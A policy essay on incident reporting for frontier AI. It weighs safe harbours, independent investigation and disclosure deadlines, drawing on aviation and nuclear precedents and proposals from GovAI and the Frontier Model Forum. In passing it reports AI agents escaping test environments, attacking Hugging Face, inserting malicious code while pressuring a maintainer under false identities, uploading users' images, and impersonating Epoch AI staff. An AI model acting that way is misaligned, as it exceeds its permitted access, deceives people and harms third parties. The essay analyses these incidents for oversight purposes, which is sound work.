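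Peach Bottom supports the claim about repairs, but Reagan National complicates it. At Peach Bottom, INPO could not get the plant's owner to change until the NRC intervened. At Reagan National, the FAA had the information and the authority to move the helicopter route but did not act for years. Similarly, the SEC had complaints about Madoff and the power to investigate him. More incident reports will not help an AI regulator much if its officials have no duty to analyse them, or if nobody outside the agency can tell when they fail to.

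To address this at the FAA, Homendy recommended an outside audit of how the agency manages safety and shares data, with the results made public. The same kind of audit would suit CAISSI, Michael's planned reporting system or the EU's AI Office. An auditor could publish how many reports led to a warning or repair without revealing what any developer reported.

A reporting system could rely on existing authorities rather than a new AI regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that these authorities could deal with some of the harms that a reporting system reveals. Reviewing their powers would show where the law has gaps. If the escaped agent had entered a hospital's server, for example, health privacy officials might already be able to act on the data breach, but they could not order the developer to change its tests.

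### Where AI differs

NASA can keep a pilot who reports an incident anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. A reporting body for frontier AI would find this much harder, because so few companies train the most capable models. An anonymous account of agents exchanging files on a secret message board would have pointed to OpenAI almost immediately. Removing enough detail to hide the company might also remove what other developers needed to learn.

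AI developers compete more directly than nuclear operators did when they founded INPO. Most electricity companies then served separate areas, whereas the leading AI companies sell similar products to the same customers. Nuclear operators also share the cost of a disaster, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires them all to contribute if damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. An AI developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident. Lawmakers could give developers a stronger common interest by requiring a similar insurance pool, but someone would have to decide how much risk each model adds.

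#### Before release and without a licence

A new type of airliner needs the FAA's approval before it carries passengers, so most aviation reports involve equipment that officials have already examined. An AI reporting system that started at a model's release would miss incidents during testing, such as most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Nuclear power is a better guide here. A company needs the NRC's permission to build a plant as well as to run it, and INPO works with new plants during construction. Equivalent oversight of AI would start when a developer first gives a powerful model tools and network access, even inside the company. The developer would report escapes from test environments and let outsiders inspect those environments before an agent reached anyone else's server.

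No American AI developer needs a federal licence to train or release a model. New York's disclosure statement comes closest to a licence, but it is not a judgement that the model is safe. INPO's threat of suspension matters because a suspended operator would still face the NRC and an insurer that knows about its problems, whereas a developer that left SAFA would face neither a licensing regulator nor such an insurer.

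#### Finding the cause

The NTSB has been explaining crashes for decades. After the collision near Reagan National, its investigators ruled out mechanical faults, tiredness and bad weather. They learned from the helicopter's voice recorder that someone aboard had pressed a microphone switch as the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, so the crew never heard those words. They also simulated other warning systems and found that one would have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the system on board.

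AI investigators do not yet have an agreed method of this kind, as the differing explanations of the Hugging Face attack show. Even with full access to a model, they might struggle to trace an agent's behaviour to its training. An AI reporting body could collect many accurate incident descriptions and still not know which change would prevent the next incident.

Speed is also a problem. The NTSB took about a year to finish its report on the collision, and an AI developer might replace the model involved in an incident within that time. But the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations within six weeks of the collision. AI investigators could likewise publish early advice on what they can already establish, such as a gap in a test environment, while they continue to study the model.

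#### Findings that may never be safe to publish

NASA can publish a pilot's account of a confusing runway sign because the account would help very few people do harm. Publishing a working jailbreak, or an accurate explanation of why it works, is more dangerous.

Software companies can publish a flaw once they have fixed it, but this works less well for AI models. A developer may be able to block one wording of a dangerous request without removing the model's ability to fulfill it, so the same request could work again in another form. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall or repair every copy.

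Some findings may therefore have to stay secret indefinitely, and outsiders will need another way to check that developers act on them. INPO's agreement with the NRC offers a partial model. CAISSI staff could observe some of the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges and receive basic data on all of them, without taking copies of the most dangerous material. Unlike NRC staff, they should not need the consent of the company concerned, because a developer could refuse it for the most important reports.

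## Whether companies that report should be protected from penalties

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA in time can usually keep flying, even if the FAA later hears about it from someone else. Some researchers and officials want a similar protection for AI developers, called a safe harbour, which would limit the penalties for, or the legal use of, a good-faith report.

The main argument for protection is that companies will not describe their own faults candidly to people who can use the description against them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), organisations are already unsure what liability they take on when they document and share an incident. Engineers who expect a lawsuit may also keep less detailed records, so even the company learns less. An essay from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, warns that product liability for software could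 make it still harder for companies to collect incidents.

Opponents argue that a negligent company could escape penalties just by filing a report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who has subpoenaed OpenAI, said developers that fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for "no blanket safe harbor" and treats liability for severe harms as the backstop in a proposed framework where federal testers could not block a release.

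The comparison with pilots also has limits. A pilot who misreads a runway sign gains nothing from the mistake and is personally at risk. A developer that tests a dangerous agent in a weak environment may have saved time and money while putting other people at risk.

Protection can therefore weaken the incentive to take care. In the earlier invented example comparing reporting with silence, reporting an incident cost the developer an expected $11 million, or $1 million if nobody could punish it for what it reported. Suppose a better monitor costs $500,000 and makes such an incident 10 percentage points less likely. For a developer that will report either way, the monitor saves an expected $1.1 million without protection and only $100,000 with it. A developer that counted only its own losses would buy the monitor only if it had no protection.

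This calculation assumes that a report wipes out the penalty completely. Many forms of protection do much less than that.

### What a safe harbour can cover

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on regulatory use | A regulator cannot use the report against the developer | Facts the regulator finds elsewhere; action by other authorities |
| Waiver of penalties | The mistake itself, however the regulator learns of it | Crimes and other exceptions in the law; lawsuits by victims |
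| Exclusion of the report from lawsuits | A plaintiff cannot use the report as evidence | The lawsuit itself, which can rely on logs, emails and testimony |
| Immunity from lawsuits | The victim's whole claim | Penalties imposed by the government |
| Exemption from public-records law | Journalists and rivals cannot demand the report from officials | Use by the officials who hold it; leaks |
| Anonymised release | The developer's name in the published version | Informed guesses; use by officials who know the name |

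In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended broader limits on when the government can use information against a frontier developer that volunteered it, according to Piper Alderman. The government has not yet committed to such limits.

A promise of this kind protects a developer only from the authorities it binds. If CISA promised not to act on a report, a state attorney general could still sue. The Justice Department's new task force organises the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The reported federal move to limit liability for 12 months would also protect developers only from the authorities it binds, so they would need a statute for reliable protection.

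Immunity from lawsuits is a much larger concession than excluding a report from evidence. Under full immunity, a victim would have no case even with excellent evidence from its own server. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes proposals to give companies immunity in exchange for safeguards such as outside audits and disclosure.

Confidentiality gives developers that report incidents only limited protection. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law's "safe harbor" is for large developers that follow an equivalent federal standard, and it does not protect a developer that reports its own negligence.

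Removing names does little to hide a developer's identity in such a small industry. Publishing totals and trends is safer for the developer, though less useful to an engineer looking for a particular fault. The Federation of American Scientists supports a federal system that would give the public some access to incident data, often in less detail than the government receives.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

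On 18 September 2026 GovAI, a think tank, published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on how to change the reporting laws in the EU and the American states. It has seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses. Officials would then hear about an agent that found a way out of its environment, even if a monitor stopped it.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, so that it no longer matters whether the escaped agent was still in testing.
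3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but could not tell whose.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve, since an investigator cannot check a developer's account against logs that no longer exist.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by running trials of safe harbours.
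7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the rest of the industry learns the lessons.

The argument for near-miss reports is that harm often depends on luck. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised action in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. The agent's fault would have been the same if a less careful maintainer had accepted the code.

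GovAI wants independent investigations because voluntary ones, including the study of the Hugging Face attack, produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. Arnold and Llerena would have a federal agency modelled on the NTSB conduct them. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they want the agency to have the power to compel documents and testimony. They would limit each investigation to the incident that triggered it and protect some confidential information by statute.

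If an investigator with these powers can obtain the logs anyway, a developer gains less by staying silent, and the government can offer it a narrower safe harbour. GovAI recommends only a trial, which is sensible given how little evidence there is about the effect on AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues say only that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours or other incentives, or for risks that the reporters themselves have an interest in monitoring.

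### The Frontier Model Forum's objections

The Frontier Model Forum's position directly conflicts with the first proposal, although its brief came out four months before GovAI's. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing so that serious reports don't get lost among them. It wants reporting duties tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, and it wants the companies that must report to help write the definitions.

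The UK AISI tests show why the volume of reports is a concern. If a developer saw the same rate across 10,000 runs, it would have about 820 runs to report. Its rate would probably be lower, since the testers allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, but even a tenth of that number would be a lot for a small office to read.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. An agent that enters another company's server and leaves without doing damage is a near miss under that definition, but it could be a full control incident under the federal practices of October 2026. To cover such cases, developers could send a brief notice whenever an agent enters an outsider's system, and only a count of events that stay inside their own environment.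 That would address much of GovAI's concern without sending officials thousands of long reports.

The Forum's second warning concerns deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause. OpenAI's handling of the Medicare case shows the danger of waiting until an investigation is finished. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the Australian government. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Slow detection and slow notification therefore both contributed to the 84-day delay. Short first notices, like those in the state laws, let companies report early without knowing the cause, and the Forum's brief does not rule them out.

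The Forum also warns that sharing information must not trigger a duty to report. Lawmakers could address this by basing the duty on the event alone. A developer whose agent had broken into a server would have to report the break-in whether or not it had told the Forum, so it could not use the Forum as a substitute for reporting. Sharing a jailbreak with the Forum would not create a new duty, so the developer would lose nothing by sharing it.

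GovAI and the Forum agree that fear of punishment makes companies less open and that some legal protection would help. Both also want lessons to reach other developers. But the Forum mainly wants to protect voluntary exchange, while GovAI wants to test protection for reports to the authorities and combine it with outside investigation.

### One design, applied to two events

SAFE, a draft set of reporting rules that appeared within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, proposes some deadlines. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out that SAFE has no legal safe harbour and no independent body to hold the reports, and nobody has formally adopted it.

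A legislature could create two reporting channels. Developers would explain what went wrong to a learning centre with no power to punish, and neither regulators nor plaintiffs could use those explanations against them. Developers would also send a regulator a short factual notice of each serious incident, along with the dates by which they had promised repairs.

In the near miss, a monitor stops the test agent just after it finds a gap in the network settings. In the serious incident, the agent gets through the gap, copies patients' records from a hospital and shuts down its booking system for a day. The deadlines for the serious incident follow SAFE's; the other deadlines are illustrative.

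| Time after discovery | Near miss | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Only the developer knows, and it closes the gap | The hospital learns when the agent broke in, which accounts it used and whom to call |
| 72 hours | No change | Affected patients learn that the agent copied their records; the regulator gets its notice |
| 4 business days | No change | The centre receives a confidential report and warns other developers about the gap |
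| 30 days | The centre receives a short report and warns other developers without naming the company | The public learns the developer's name and the preliminary findings |
| 90 days | The centre and the regulator learn whether the developer has finished the repair | The public learns this too |
| End of the year | The public sees how many near misses of each type occurred | The public sees the independent investigator's findings, or learns why they are late |

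After the near miss, the regulator could punish the developer for failing to report, lying or missing the repair date, but not for the gap itself. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, likewise combines safe harbours with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The developer would still be liable for negligence after the serious incident if the regulator or the hospital could prove it from other evidence. Suppose the developer admitted in its confidential report that an engineer had noticed the gap in May. The hospital could not quote that admission in court, but it could demand the engineer's emails from May and question the engineer under oath.

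The harder case is a developer that reports the near miss and promises a repair but never makes it, so a second agent gets through the same gap. A broad waiver might protect the developer both times. Under this design, the first explanation would stay confidential, but the regulator would already know about the missed repair date and could penalise the developer for it. This answers the strongest objection to safe harbours, but only if someone checks the repairs.

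### What victims and the public need

A victim needs to be warned quickly, and the warning needs to reach someone who can act on it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox. The victim also needs enough detail to find the damage and should be free to use that detail in court. Therefore, no safe harbour should cover the notice to the victim or excuse a delay in sending it.

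Incidents may affect far more people than organisations. OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms, according to ITWeb. A yearly total would help researchers, but each user needs to know about their own image.

Existing law gives some people affected by incidents a right to be told about them, and a new safe harbour should preserve that right. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that all 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

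Victims may also have trouble winning compensation. The main federal law on hacking requires proof of intentional access, which Fischer and Presta think is hard to establish when an AI system acts by itself. One alternative in Haykel's comparison is no-fault compensation, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The hospital could then recover its costs without using the developer's report. The scheme would still need separate penalties for carelessness, because a developer might otherwise treat the payments as an ordinary expense.

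*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers and impersonated its staff. As an affected party, Epoch called for informed consent before such tests, active monitoring during them and full reporting afterwards. Epoch and Trajectory Labs both published accounts, although no regulator required it. Neely attributes this to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish, a pressure that is missing when only the developer knows what happened.

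### Separating the body that learns from the one that punishes

A learning centre without enforcement powers would give companies one less reason to stay silent, as NASA does for pilots. But it would still need a rule for what to do when it learns of something reckless. Requiring it to keep quiet may protect a company that is about to hurt someone, but if it can tell the regulator whenever it is worried, developers will treat it as part of the regulator.

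The law would have to define the exceptions in advance. Imminent danger to life, deliberate crimes and falsified reports are reasonable candidates, since a company acting in good faith has little to fear from them. An exception for "gross negligence" would be riskier because a company could not be sure, when it reported, how a court would judge its conduct.

Separation also helps less when the developer is easy to identify or the victim has already gone public, because the regulator will investigate anyway. A safe harbour then mainly affects how fully the developer explains the cause. Separation is therefore most useful for near misses and internal incidents, which outsiders are least likely to discover. It does not settle how severely to punish negligence after serious harm, which depends on fairness and deterrence as much as on information.

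### A trial that could settle part of the dispute

To measure whether a safe harbour makes developers report more of their incidents, independent auditors would need to read a random sample of each developer's logs before and after it takes effect, and count the events the developer should have reported. Counting only the reports would not be enough, because they could rise either because developers were more honest or because there were more incidents. Suppose the auditors found 40 events in a six-month sample without protection, of which the developer had reported 10, and 40 in the next sample, with protection, of which it had reported 30. The share reported would have risen from 25% to 75%.

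With so few developers, officials could start protecting half of them from penalties in January and the rest in July. This would help separate the effect of the protection from the effect of a new model or an industry-wide scandal. The auditors should also compare the developers' explanations with the evidence, and track how long repairs take and how often the same fault returns. Developers would have to preserve their logs under the same rules throughout, and the auditors would need access that developers could not withdraw.

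Singapore has proposed a pilot that could supply a second source of data. On 28 October 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that a small group of countries and other interested parties agree on common incident categories and share reports of incidents and near misses. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he noted that governments and businesses using the models also encounter failures. Their reports would reveal some events that developers had missed or left out.

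If developers reported a much larger share of events under protection and repaired faults at least as quickly, there would be a good case for making the safe harbour permanent. If the share barely changed, the public would have given up some accountability for nothing. If reporting rose but faults also recurred more often, that would support opponents' fear that protection makes companies careless. Officials could then protect the first report of a fault but not a second report of the same fault.
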